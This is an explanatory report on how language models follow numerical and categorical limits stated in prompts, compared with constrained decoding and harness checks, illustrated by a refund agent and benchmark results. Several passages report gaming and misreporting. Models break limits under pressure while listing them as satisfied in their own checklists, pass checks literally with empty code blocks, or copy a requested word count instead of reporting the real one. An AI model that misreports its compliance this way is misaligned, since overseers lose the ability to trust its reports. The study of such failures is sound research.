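# How well language models keep to stated limits, and what constrained decoding changes

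## Two ways to limit what a language model does

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies use these models to answer customers, fill in forms, write code and operate other software, and in nearly all of these uses someone wants to restrict the output. For example, a summary must stay under 200 words, a form field must hold one of five listed values, or a purchase must not exceed a given sum. A limit is a rule that separates permitted outputs or actions from those that are not permitted. Research papers mostly use the word "constraint".

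A developer can state a limit in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts writing, and rely on the model to comply. Alternatively, the developer can use constrained decoding, which changes the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text so that the output cannot break the limit. Both methods act on the same process, in which the model writes text one small piece at a time, and most of the difference between them follows from how that process works.

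### Tokens and the choice of the next one

The small pieces are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, explains that until recently models could not count the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few chunks rather than ten letters. An algorithm fixes the vocabulary of tokens in advance, usually by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of adjacent symbols, so that common words become single tokens and rare words stay in pieces. Barolo puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) gives about 50,000 for GPT-2, 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3, so Barolo's upper figure is already too low.

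The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. If u_i is the score of token i, its probability is exp(u_i) divided by the sum of exp(u_j) over all tokens j. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a toy example in *Speech and Language Processing* with four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

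The program then picks one token, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which makes the text repetitive. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability, so it occasionally picks an odd one. The usual compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and that of "that" falls to 0.02. The program appends the chosen token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

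The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because the exponential of any number is positive. A prompt can therefore reduce an unwanted token's probability to one in a million, but it cannot rule the token out. Some samplers do discard unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the k most probable, and greedy decoding discards all but one. These methods select tokens by probability without checking them against the rule, so a forbidden token that the model scores highly still gets through.

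### A refund agent

The example used throughout is an online shop that uses a language model to handle complaints. The model is the core of an agent, meaning that its output triggers actions. An ordinary program called a harness passes customers' messages to the model, executes the model's tool calls (structured text that requests actions) and can stop the agent. The shop sets three limits.

| Limit | As a sentence in the prompt | As a formal rule |
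|---|---|---|
| Amount | "Never refund more than 50 dollars." | If the action is a refund, the amount is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 50 |
| Choice | "Answer each complaint with a refund, an exchange or an escalation to a colleague." | action ∈ {refund, exchange, escalate} |
| Daily count | "Issue no more than three refunds a day." | refunds already issued today + 1 ≤ 3 |

The amount and the daily count are numerical limits because they bound a quantity. The choice is a categorical limit, which confines the agent to named options. A ban on named options, such as a list of forbidden words, is also categorical.

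The first two formal rules fit into a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values of a structured output. *Strict tool use*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, has similar examples. One restricts a temperature unit to a list of two words, and another restricts the number of passengers on a flight to a list of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The shop could likewise restrict refund amounts to a list of the whole numbers from 1 to 50, though the list would grow to 5,000 entries if it wanted to refund cents. The daily count does not fit into a schema because it depends on a number that appears in no single tool call. It is a running limit, a limit on a total over many actions, so something outside the model has to keep the tally.

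The sentence and the formal rule in each row do not set quite the same limit, because the programmer who writes the rule has to settle questions that a reader of the prompt can leave open. The programmer must decide whether "50 dollars" includes the shipping fee, whether it applies per order or per customer, and whether "a day" ends at midnight. Even "word" needs a definition. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), which pairs 36 prompt sentences with 36 checking programs, states in the prompt itself that a word is anything between two spaces, so "state-of-the-art" counts as one.

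The wording of a limit also affects how well models comply with it. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested the same limits in several wordings. One rewording lowered compliance with an exact count and with a required keyword more than with a range of 8 to 12, where the effect was statistically compatible with zero. A formal rule, by contrast, permits the same set of outputs however the developer describes it in the documentation.

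Another difference is that limits written in a prompt can contradict each other without anyone noticing. A prompt can demand exactly 50 words, ten sentences and at least eight words in each sentence, which no text can satisfy. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* filters out such combinations before testing, but people rarely check prompts in real use this way.

### The forms of a numerical limit

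Numerical limits can take forms other than "at most 50". In *ScopeIF*, a method for training models to follow precise instructions, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) split every limit into a scope (the part of the response it governs), a target (what is measured there) and a range (the values allowed). The range takes one of six forms. Four are absolute, and the other two tie the permitted value to another quantity in the same response.

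The table gives an example of each form of limit for the refund agent. It also shows the share of limits of that form that each of two models satisfied in Wen and colleagues' test, which was about written text, not refunds. Seed-2.0-Pro was the strongest of the large commercial models they tested, and Qwen3-4B is a small open model.

| Form of the range | Refund-agent version | Seed-2.0-Pro | Qwen3-4B |
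|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided bound | Refund at most 50 dollars | 80.3% | 56.7% |
| Prohibition (the value must be zero) | No refunds on gift cards | 82.0% | 65.4% |
| Exact value | Offer exactly two exchange options | 61.0% | 26.8% |
| Interval | Offer a voucher of 5 to 10 dollars | 61.5% | 27.9% |
| Comparison with another quantity | Refund no more than the price quoted in the same message | 68.9% | 38.7% |
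| Equation with another quantity | Refund exactly half the price quoted | 40.2% | 12.3% |

Both models keep to caps and bans most often and to equations least often. This is mildly good news for the refund agent, whose limits are caps and a short list. The success rates should be read with some caution, since the models had to follow up to twelve limits per instruction. A judge model marked the responses by writing and running its own counting code, and in a check it agreed with human annotators on 93.5 percent of limits. Seed-2.0-Pro also generated the limits for the data set, which may have raised its scores.

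The "exact value" row also covers more than counts. Wen and colleagues treat any yes-or-no requirement, such as "the response must be valid JSON" (JSON is a common text format for structured data), as a quantity that must equal one. The refund agent's choice among three actions can be made numerical in the same way, by requiring that the number of actions from outside the list be zero. Whether a limit is numerical or categorical therefore depends partly on how it is written. The distinction is still useful because a list of three words and a sum of money place different demands on a model and on a decoder.

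### Where enforcement can happen

The shop can act at three points: before the model writes, while it writes, and after it has written.

A limit stated in the prompt is a **prompt-based limit**, and the model may or may not obey it. Developers usually put such limits in the system prompt, a text that the software places before the user's input without displaying it. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. The sentences they reprint include a numerical limit, that each bullet point should have at least one or two sentences unless the user asks otherwise. Prompts are useful for limits like this because a sentence can include an exception that would be tedious to formalise.

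**The decoder.** At each step, a program checks every token in the vocabulary against a formal rule and produces a mask, a list of the tokens that the decoder may and may not choose. The probability of every token that fails the check becomes zero, and the decoder samples from the rest (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*). If the refund agent has written a 7 in the amount field, the mask rules out any further digit, because even 70 would exceed the limit. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) distinguishes masking, which removes some continuations altogether, from prompting and extra training, which only change the probabilities that the softmax assigns to tokens. The paper adds that if the masking engine is exact, any output it completes satisfies the rule, but nothing guarantees that the output will be completed or make sense.

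**The harness.** The harness can check the model's tool call before executing it. It can refuse a 75-dollar refund, send the call back with an error message, or pass the case to a person. This check can use facts that aren't in the model's text, such as the price in the order database or the number of refunds since midnight, which the shop needs to enforce its daily limit. The drawback is that the model has already produced the bad output, so the harness must either spend more compute on another attempt or give up.

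A developer can use more than one of the three. Anthropic tells developers that with strict tool use they don't need to validate and retry tool calls. Yet according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the company's Python software still validates the model's response before returning it, which seems sensible.

The three points differ in who can use them. Anyone who can type to a model can state a limit in a prompt, and people using a chat application usually have no other option. Whoever runs the program that executes the model's actions can add a harness check, which works with any model because it needs no access to the model's internals. Constrained decoding requires the most access, because the mask has to act on token probabilities at every step. People who run an open model on their own machines can do this with free libraries; *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language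 Model Inference* (2026) names llguidance, Outlines and XGrammar.

Everyone else depends on what the provider offers. Anthropic accepts a schema with a request and applies it during sampling. OpenAI promises in *Structured Outputs* that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value outside a permitted list. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers schemas for Anthropic's models and for open ones. These are the vendors' own descriptions. Customers can use only the kinds of rule that the provider's interface accepts. Anthropic, for example, supports only part of the standard schema language.

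### What to count

A compliance rate is the share of outputs, actions or whole runs that stay within the limit, and it means little unless the reader knows which of these it counts. For the refund agent, an output is one reply by the model, an action is one tool call, and a run might be a full day of work. If the agent takes 40 actions a day, 98 percent of its actions comply, and violations occur independently, then the share of days without any violation is 0.98^40, or about 45 percent. Real violations probably cluster, which would make that share higher, but still below 98 percent.

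A similar gap appears when one output has to satisfy several limits at once. In Wen and colleagues' test, Seed-2.0-Pro satisfied 69.5 percent of the individual limits, but the same responses satisfied all the limits of an instruction only 21.8 percent of the time.

With agents, we can also choose whether to count the calls a model attempts or only those that go through. If the model writes an over-limit call for 75 dollars and the harness blocks it, the model has broken the limit but no money has moved. A study of prompts should count the attempt, though a shop owner may care only about the money.

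These rates don't measure whether the agent did the right thing. An agent can refund 50 dollars to a customer who paid 14, or refund a customer who asked for an exchange, and still stay within the limit. Such outputs are valid but wrong. An agent that escalates every complaint also complies perfectly, but it isn't useful. An output can also be right but invalid. In Anthropic's flight example, a model without strict mode might give the correct number of passengers as the text "2" when the schema requires the number 2.

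Compliance can improve while correctness falls. Maninger and colleagues had models write requests to web services and checked each request against the service's published specification and a reference solution. When they added relevant pages of the specification to the prompt, the models invented fewer illegal elements. But when the task already supplied the address, the share of correct requests fell by 3 percent relative to the baseline, because the models filled in optional parameters that nobody had asked for.

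### The kinds of evidence

No single method measures all of this. Seven kinds of evidence bear on it, and each answers a different question.

- Automatically checked tests give a model a prompt with a countable limit and run a program over the reply. They show how often single outputs comply, and for which models and forms of limit.
- Cross-language tests repeat such prompts in other languages, and can tell whether a limit that holds in English also holds in, say, Thai.
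- Trials with agents let a model act over many steps under a budget or a policy. Only here can one see compliance per action and per run.
- Formal argument settles what masking guarantees if the software is free of errors, and at what cost to the model's probabilities.
- Conformance tests find out whether actual decoding engines live up to that, by feeding them many schemas and looking for the ones they reject or get wrong.
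- Direct comparisons run the same model on the same tasks with a prompt alone and with constrained decoding. They are the best evidence on what enforcement changes, for correctness as well as for compliance.
- Records from systems in use, such as reports of overspent budgets, show which failures occur outside the laboratory. They cannot give a rate, since nobody files a report when an agent stays within its limit.

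## Tests of limits stated in the prompt

A very short program can mark an automatically checked test. To check a limit of 200 words, it splits the reply at the spaces and counts the pieces. To check for banned words, it searches the text, and to check a form, it compares each field with the schema. Researchers can mark tens of thousands of replies this way, and anyone who has the program can repeat the marking.

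The program first has to find the text it should mark. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tells models to put their answers between two tags and marks only the text between them. Three of its 15 models omitted the tags in more than a quarter of their replies. When the tags were missing, the program marked the whole reply, including any working notes, so a good answer could fail because of the notes before it.

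The method goes back to IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023 with 25 types of checkable limit. Soon after, Jiang and colleagues released FollowBench, which added up to five limits to a prompt, one at a time, and used GPT-4 to judge those that a program could not mark. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that IFEval's prompts contain only about 1.5 limits on average. Newer tests cover prompts with 12 or 20 limits, very long texts and conversations.

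### Lengths and sums

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models only on length limits. Its 10,800 prompts combine 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese) and three forms of limit: exactly, at most and at least. The models date from early 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are a better guide to which limits are hard than to how well current models keep to them.

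The test reports a score from 0 to 100, which is not a compliance rate. Let d be the length written minus the length demanded, divided by the length demanded. When the prompt demands an exact length, the score is 100·e^(5d) if the reply is too short and 100·e^(−2d) if it is too long. A reply that is 10 percent too long scores 82, and one that is 10 percent too short scores 61. Zhang and colleagues penalise short replies more because a reader can cut surplus text but cannot add what is missing.

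When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 75.4. Nineteen models scored above 90 on maximum lengths, but only six did on minimum lengths. Models in Wen and colleagues' test also kept to maximums far more often than to exact values. A model can meet a maximum length, unlike an exact or minimum one, by writing very little.

Scores fell as the required length grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for hitting an exact length, for example, fell from 81 at 256 words to 37 at 2,048. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored above 40. At 8,192 words, more than 10 percent of replies on average either stopped early or refused the task.

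Exact word counts are hard for models partly because nothing keeps a tally of words as they write token by token. The number of tokens doesn't give the number of words, since a word may take one token or four, so the model has to estimate its progress from the text itself. To hit an exact length, it must also plan for an ending many sentences ahead, and it can't delete a sentence once the decoder has appended it. A ban on a word is much easier to follow, because the model only has to avoid a few particular tokens at each step.

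Zhang and colleagues tested for this weakness by having each model append a word count to its text. Models typically exceeded short limits but reported fewer words than they had written, and they fell short of long limits but reported more words than they had written. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when its text had a different length, so it probably copied the number from the prompt. These errors fit the explanation above but don't prove it, because a model might track its length internally and still report it inaccurately.

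A budget limits the sum of the numbers in a reply rather than the reply's length. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) had models divide a fixed amount of transmission power among K radio channels to carry the most data. The reply had to be a list of exactly K non-negative numbers whose total did not exceed the budget. Their program distinguishes malformed lists, lists of the wrong length and totals over budget, and sends the model a message naming the error.

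The tests showed that models can come close to the best possible division and still break the budget or the format, which makes the reply invalid. Reliability fell as K grew, but the error messages improved it substantially. The checker typically tolerates an excess of only one millionth, so a model that splits 100 units into three shares of 33.34 fails because the total is 0.02 too high. That excess might not matter to a radio engineer, but a payment system would probably reject the transfer.

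### Fields and permitted values

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) covers the newest models in these tests. In August 2026, Verma ran nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic on general-knowledge and financial questions. Each model had to name the entities in a question, gather facts about them and answer. Each step had its own schema, which Verma gave only in the prompt. Pydantic, a standard Python library, then validated the reply. If validation failed, the reply went back to the model with the error message, up to three times.

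The table gives the share of attempts, including retries, that failed validation.

| Model | Attempts | Failed | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | Code fence around the reply |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | Code fence around the reply |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | Returned the schema instead of filling it in |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | Text too long |
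| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 13.6% | Identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 5.3% | Identifier in the wrong form |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | Text too long |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 4.1% | Identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 3.5% | Identifier in the wrong form |

A code fence is a pair of marks that make a chat window display text as code, but it stops a program from reading the reply as JSON. All 475 of Haiku 4.5's first attempts had one. When Verma stripped the fences from all 681 fenced replies, only 48 percent passed. Most of the others contained a text that was too long.

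The hidden violations also made the retries less effective. When a reply was wrapped in a code fence, the validator returned an error about unreadable JSON, with nothing about the length limit. Haiku 4.5 used up all its attempts in 24 runs, and in 23 of these it had received the message about length only once. Even so, 948 of the 973 runs across all models finished with valid output at every step.

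Models broke a cap on text length in 590 attempts, including violations under fences. Only eight attempts failed mainly because a value wasn't on a permitted list, and none failed because a number was outside its permitted range. That is encouraging for the refund agent's choice of action and refund amount, but nobody in Verma's test pressed the model for a larger number, as a dissatisfied customer would.

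Many of the length violations were small. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters where the cap was 250. When Verma checked the same stored replies against a schema with caps two to four times as high, all 18 of Sonnet's length violations disappeared and its failure rate fell from 15.7 to 5.6 percent. Raising each cap by 26 percent would have had the same effect, since none of the 18 texts exceeded its cap by more than that.

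Pydantic checks mechanically whether a reply passes. Verma's own program classified the causes of failure, and it agreed with his blind labels on only 69 of 100 failures. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, he could not confirm by eye that a text was too long, which reflects the limits of human counting more than errors by the program. The test did not examine whether the answers were correct.

### Rules that run against a model's habits

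Some limits require a model to do something it would not do by default. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each, such as which libraries the code may use. Two of the six rules in each task conflicted with the usual way of writing such a program. Over 247 completed runs, the code satisfied 90.5 percent of these rules and 99.8 percent of the others.

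Of the 47 failures, 36 came from two rules about styling web pages. Models broke a ban on putting styles directly in the page's code in 19 of 21 runs. A second experiment tested one model, a version of Claude Opus, on eight other bans. The model kept to seven in every run but broke the eighth, on the Python library urllib, in all nine runs. It didn't use urllib to fetch the web page, but it did use part of the library to split up the address. It may have treated the ban as covering only fetching, an interpretation that a ban written as a sentence allows but a formal rule on imports would rule out.

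Tang mainly tested whether the form of the instructions matters, writing the same rules as full sentences, as short phrases and as a line of tags such as "[!Y]NO_TW". The code satisfied 97.0, 96.3 and 97.2 percent of the rules respectively, and the difference between sentences and tags was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The tags made the rules about 71 percent shorter. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* found that wording did affect exact counts and required keywords, so Tang's result may hold only for rules that models either follow almost always or break by habit.

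The scoring program first reported 73 failures, but more than a third of them were scoring errors. Fixing one scoring rule removed six, and a human review then found 20 more, including cases where the program had matched forbidden words in comments or confused variable names with library names. Some of the remaining 47 failures reflect contradictory rules. One task required a separate styling file but also required everything to be in a single file.

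### Many limits at once

Purpura and colleagues built MOSAIC, a test of 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, reviews, help pages and memos. Each prompt contains between 1 and 20 limits from a pool of 21. In November 2025, they tested seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

Compliance depended more on the combination of model and limit than on the model alone. When told to put the body of the text into a dashed list, Llama 3.3 did so 99 percent of the time and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 7 percent of the time. But the DeepSeek model avoided banned keywords 91 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for Llama. When a prompt had between 7 and 15 limits, the share that models satisfied rose and fell depending on which limits were in the list. Above 15, nearly all models satisfied a smaller share.

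MOSAIC also recorded each limit's position in the list. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models complied more often with limits near the beginning, and Mixtral, Claude and Gemini with later ones. The first result is doubtful because late positions exist only in prompts with many limits, where compliance is lower anyway. This can't explain why Mixtral, Claude and Gemini did better on later limits. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* shuffled the order of up to 12 limits and found almost no relation between position and compliance. A developer probably shouldn't spend much time on ordering the limits.

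MOSAIC's marking is lenient. Its programs give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as compliance. GPT-4o mini judged the limits that no program could check, such as avoiding contradictions. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the annotators. Every model passed the contradiction check over 99 percent of the time, so that check does little to distinguish them.

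*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* is stricter and covers stronger models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. It uses 4,527 prompts with 1 to 12 limits and judges replies only with programs. On average across the 15 models, the share of limits satisfied in a prompt with k limits is about 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), which gives 41 percent at eight limits. The share of replies that satisfy all their limits falls much faster, from 71 percent with one limit to 5.7 percent with eight.

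In the paper's formula, the share of fully compliant replies to a prompt with k limits is e^(−0.376k) + 0.003, so each further limit removes a little under a third of what was left. The fitted values for one, two, three and four limits are 69, 47, 33 and 23 percent, and the largest drop among them is from one limit to two. The paper calls this a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change such as water freezing, but the curve has no threshold. Individual models may drop more suddenly than the average of 15 does, but the paper's explanation doesn't need a threshold either. It is that limits fail almost independently, so the chance of satisfying all of them is roughly the product of the separate chances.

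That explanation is only partly right. If each limit had a 41 percent chance of being met and failures were independent, fewer than one reply in a thousand would meet all eight, but 5.7 percent did. The averages also don't show how much models and limits differ. GPT-5.5 met every limit in at least half of its replies when given six limits, and Claude 4.7 Opus did so when given five. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three limits or fewer.

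Some limits are also harder to keep than others when a prompt states several. Models wrote the required number of paragraphs every time when this was the only limit, but only 40 percent of the time across all prompts. They avoided a forbidden word 98 percent of the time when that was the only limit, and 90 percent across all prompts. The smaller drop for the forbidden word again suggests that bans are easier to keep than counts, as one would expect if a count requires attention throughout the reply and a ban does not.

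The paper tested three remedies, each on three models. Instructions to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Having the model check and revise its own reply raised the number of limits it could handle by one or two, and so did giving it five separate attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time would succeed at least once in five tries 83 percent of the time. The actual gain was about two-fifths of what such a calculation predicts, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same prompts. A harness that only repeats rejected requests will therefore gain less than it would if attempts were independent.

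Some replies met only the literal wording of a limit. One limit required code blocks, and 82 percent of the replies that passed contained empty ones. The checking program had no rule against empty blocks.

### Reasoning before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final reply, so it could in principle draft a text, count the words and correct it. Zhang and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this. The method helped somewhat with short texts but failed with long ones. They conclude that reasoning models are better at keeping to lengths, and o3-mini scored highest on exact lengths. Their results for closely related models with and without reasoning are less clear.

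| Model, without → with reasoning | Exactly | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 → 61.3 | 96.8 → 96.5 | 90.1 → 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 → 44.0 | 95.2 → 90.2 | 84.7 → 91.2 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 48.7 → 50.6 | 99.9 → 97.8 | 89.3 → 85.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 54.3 → 47.7 | 96.7 → 93.8 | 79.7 → 74.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 → 57.8 | 97.2 → 93.0 | 87.4 → 87.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.1 → 57.7 | 95.6 → 89.9 | 90.3 → 89.6 |

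With reasoning, four of the six pairs did better on exact lengths, one of them barely, and all six did worse on caps. The losses are mostly small, and six pairs from early 2025 don't establish a general rule, but they don't support the idea that reasoning makes models follow limits better in general. In MOSAIC, too, the small reasoning models' performance dropped more than the others' once prompts had over 15 limits.

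Reasoning also uses tokens, and tests usually cap the total. When *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* raised the cap for Claude 4.7 Opus from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model rose from tenth place to second. With a higher cap, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five limits rather than three. At the lower cap, the test partly measured whether the model finished its answer. Comparisons of reasoning and ordinary models are hard to interpret if they don't report the cap.

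### Restating a limit and then breaking it

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) tested whether models break limits because they lose track of them. Each six-turn conversation began with a research brief that contained five to eight firm limits, such as resource caps, and a few banned approaches. The user then pressed for improvements, for example by telling the model to make the proposal more novel or to add a component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof had the model restate the limits in a separate request.

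The models restated the limits almost perfectly. This rules out the explanation that the limits had become unavailable to them, though it doesn't test memory, because the brief was still in the text they received. Kruthof then counted the runs in which a model restated the limits correctly but stretched or broke at least one in its final proposal. Programs can't check most limits of this kind, so two language models served as judges.

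| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The two columns differ too much for either to be treated as a measured violation rate. Most cases fall between full compliance and a slightly stretched limit, and the judges draw the line in different places. User pressure also doesn't account for all of the violations. Opus judged that Flash-Lite's proposals already fell short in 42 percent of conversations at the first turn, before the user had pushed for anything, and in 79 percent at the second.

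The judges do agree that pressure lowers compliance, and so do human raters. The raters, who did not know the model or condition, found an outright violation in 7.7 percent of single-reply runs and 36.6 percent of runs under pressure. They were also stricter than the program that used a language model to check the limits one by one. On 486 limits that both marked, the raters found 27 violations and the language model found none.

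The kind of limit mattered here as well. Proposals failed to keep to 2.5 percent of the prohibitions and 19.8 percent of the limits on resources, although a language model sorted the limits into these types. Reminding the models of the brief after the second and fourth turns reduced the rate for Qwen3-235B from 55 to 36 percent but barely changed it for Llama 3.3.

Kruthof's prompts also had the models end with a checklist of the limits. In 229 cases, the five commercial models' checklists included a limit that the proposal had stretched or broken. The checklists marked the limit as satisfied in 223 of these cases and as broken in none, so a harness that relied on them would have caught none of these cases.

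## The same limits in different languages

If the refund shop also sells to customers in India, Germany and Korea, its developers will want to know whether "never refund more than 50 dollars" works as well in Hindi or Korean as in English. The cleanest test changes only the language of the instruction and keeps the task, the limit and the language of the answer fixed. If compliance then differs, the cause must be the instruction or how well the model understands it.

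Most multilingual tests instead translate the whole prompt and require an answer in the same language. This is closer to how people use models, but it changes several things at once. The model has to understand and write another language, and the checking program has to handle it.

The effect of changing languages depends on which part of the task changes. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) separately varied the languages of the instruction, material and response, in 27 combinations. The average score was 0.829 when all three matched, 0.795 when only the instruction was in a different language, 0.746 when only the material was, and 0.694 when only the response was. These figures reflect mismatches between languages, not the difficulty of any one language. Still, they suggest that a test that changes the response language can find a large gap even if the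 model understands the instruction fairly well.

### Changing only the language of the instruction

*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the cleaner design for translation tasks. A typical task is to translate marketing text from English to Japanese while using a glossary's terms and keeping the web page's code intact. Each task comes with instructions in Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, but the source text and the target language stay the same. There are 4,506 tasks with one limit and 2,838 with two or three.

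Programs check the glossary terms, the data structure, the layout and the code, and a judge model rates style and the use of background information. A reply that breaks any limit checked by a program scores zero. Otherwise its score is the average of the judge's ratings, or 1 if the task has no limits on style or background. Because a reply can earn partial credit for style, the results are not quite compliance rates.

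The table shows each model's lowest and highest score across the seven instruction languages. The spread is the difference between the two scores divided by the model's average.

| Model | One limit | Spread | Several limits | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.36–0.47 | 26.9% | 0.05–0.09 | 53.8% |
| Hy-MT2 1.8B | 0.72–0.84 | 15.6% | 0.52–0.63 | 19.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.71–0.75 | 5.5% | 0.56–0.60 | 7.0% |
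| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.81–0.85 | 4.8% | 0.77–0.80 | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.90–0.93 | 3.3% | 0.84–0.85 | 1.2% |

The language of the instruction matters a lot for the smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, and very little for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When given a single limit, every model did best, or tied for best, with English or Chinese instructions.

The 53.8 percent figure exaggerates a difference of only four points between two very low scores, both rounded to two decimals. In points, the small model's gap shrank from 11 to 4 when tasks combined several limits, because its scores fell sharply in every language. Combining limits made the tasks harder but did not increase the effect of the instruction's language. Across all models, the average gap was 5.4 points with one limit and 5.0 with several.

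A badly translated instruction would probably lower every model's scores, so Gemini's nearly equal scores across languages also suggest that the translations are sound. But Sun and colleagues didn't test length limits or forbidden words, and all seven languages have plenty of training text. Their results don't show how well models would keep to a length limit written in Yoruba.

### Changing the language of the answer too

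*IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) translated IFEval's prompts into 14 Indic languages. Native speakers checked the translations, and 321 prompts passed in every language. The table gives the share of these prompts for which a model's reply met all the limits.

| Model | English | Hindi | Average of the 14 | Lowest of the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% (Odia) |
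| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 80.4% (Sanskrit) |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9% | 88.8% | 79.8% | 70.1% (Sanskrit) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 79.4% | 72.0% | 63.5% (Odia) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2% | 85.0% | 76.1% | 64.8% (Sanskrit) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.6% | 42.7% | 26.9% | 17.1% (Odia) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 70.4% | 53.6% | 24.4% | 17.4% (Gujarati) |

The gap between English and the Indic average is 5 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 51 for Llama 3.2 3B. English scores predict this gap poorly. Llama 3.3 beats Gemma 3 27B in English but scores lower on average in the Indic languages. Aya Expanse has a large gap even though Cohere built it for multilingual use.

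In translated prompts, models kept best to limits on format, such as a number of bullet points. They also avoided forbidden words well, but they often failed to include a required word or to use it the required number of times. In English tests, too, bans are easier to follow than counts. Gemma models sometimes broke a limit on the language of the reply by adding a translation in parentheses. This might help a reader, but the checking program counts it as a failure.

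Jayakumar and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning raised scores by about 5 to 8 points. It also narrowed the gap between English and the other languages, except in the smallest model, where the gap barely changed. In Zhang and colleagues' length tests, by contrast, all six models with reasoning did worse on caps.

*Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 in 30 languages. Its score averages strict and lenient marking, and counts both single limits and whole prompts. The average score across all models was 76.2 in English, 70.7 in German, 65.8 in Chinese, 50.0 in Nepali, 44.8 in Kazakh and 29.2 in Yoruba. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, fell from 90.3 in English to 62.3 in Yoruba, and Mistral Large fell from 81.9 to 17.8.

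Larger models did better, but they still scored poorly in the weakest languages. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 73.7 in English and 19.8 in Yoruba, while the version with 72 billion scored 85.7 and 27.6. The tenfold increase in size raised the Yoruba score by only about 8 points, probably because neither version was trained on much Yoruba text.

Zeng and colleagues compared how well models keep to different kinds of limit, mainly in Arabic and Chinese. The best models' scores on punctuation limits differed by less than 3 points between the two languages. On tasks that combine parts, such as repeating the request before answering it, scores were 19 points lower in Arabic.

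*XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, also from 2024, in English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Each instruction was split into yes-or-no questions, such as whether each section has at most two sentences. GPT-4o answered the same English questions about every reply, whatever the reply's language. Its answers matched those of human annotators 94.7 percent of the time overall and 92.3 percent in Swahili.

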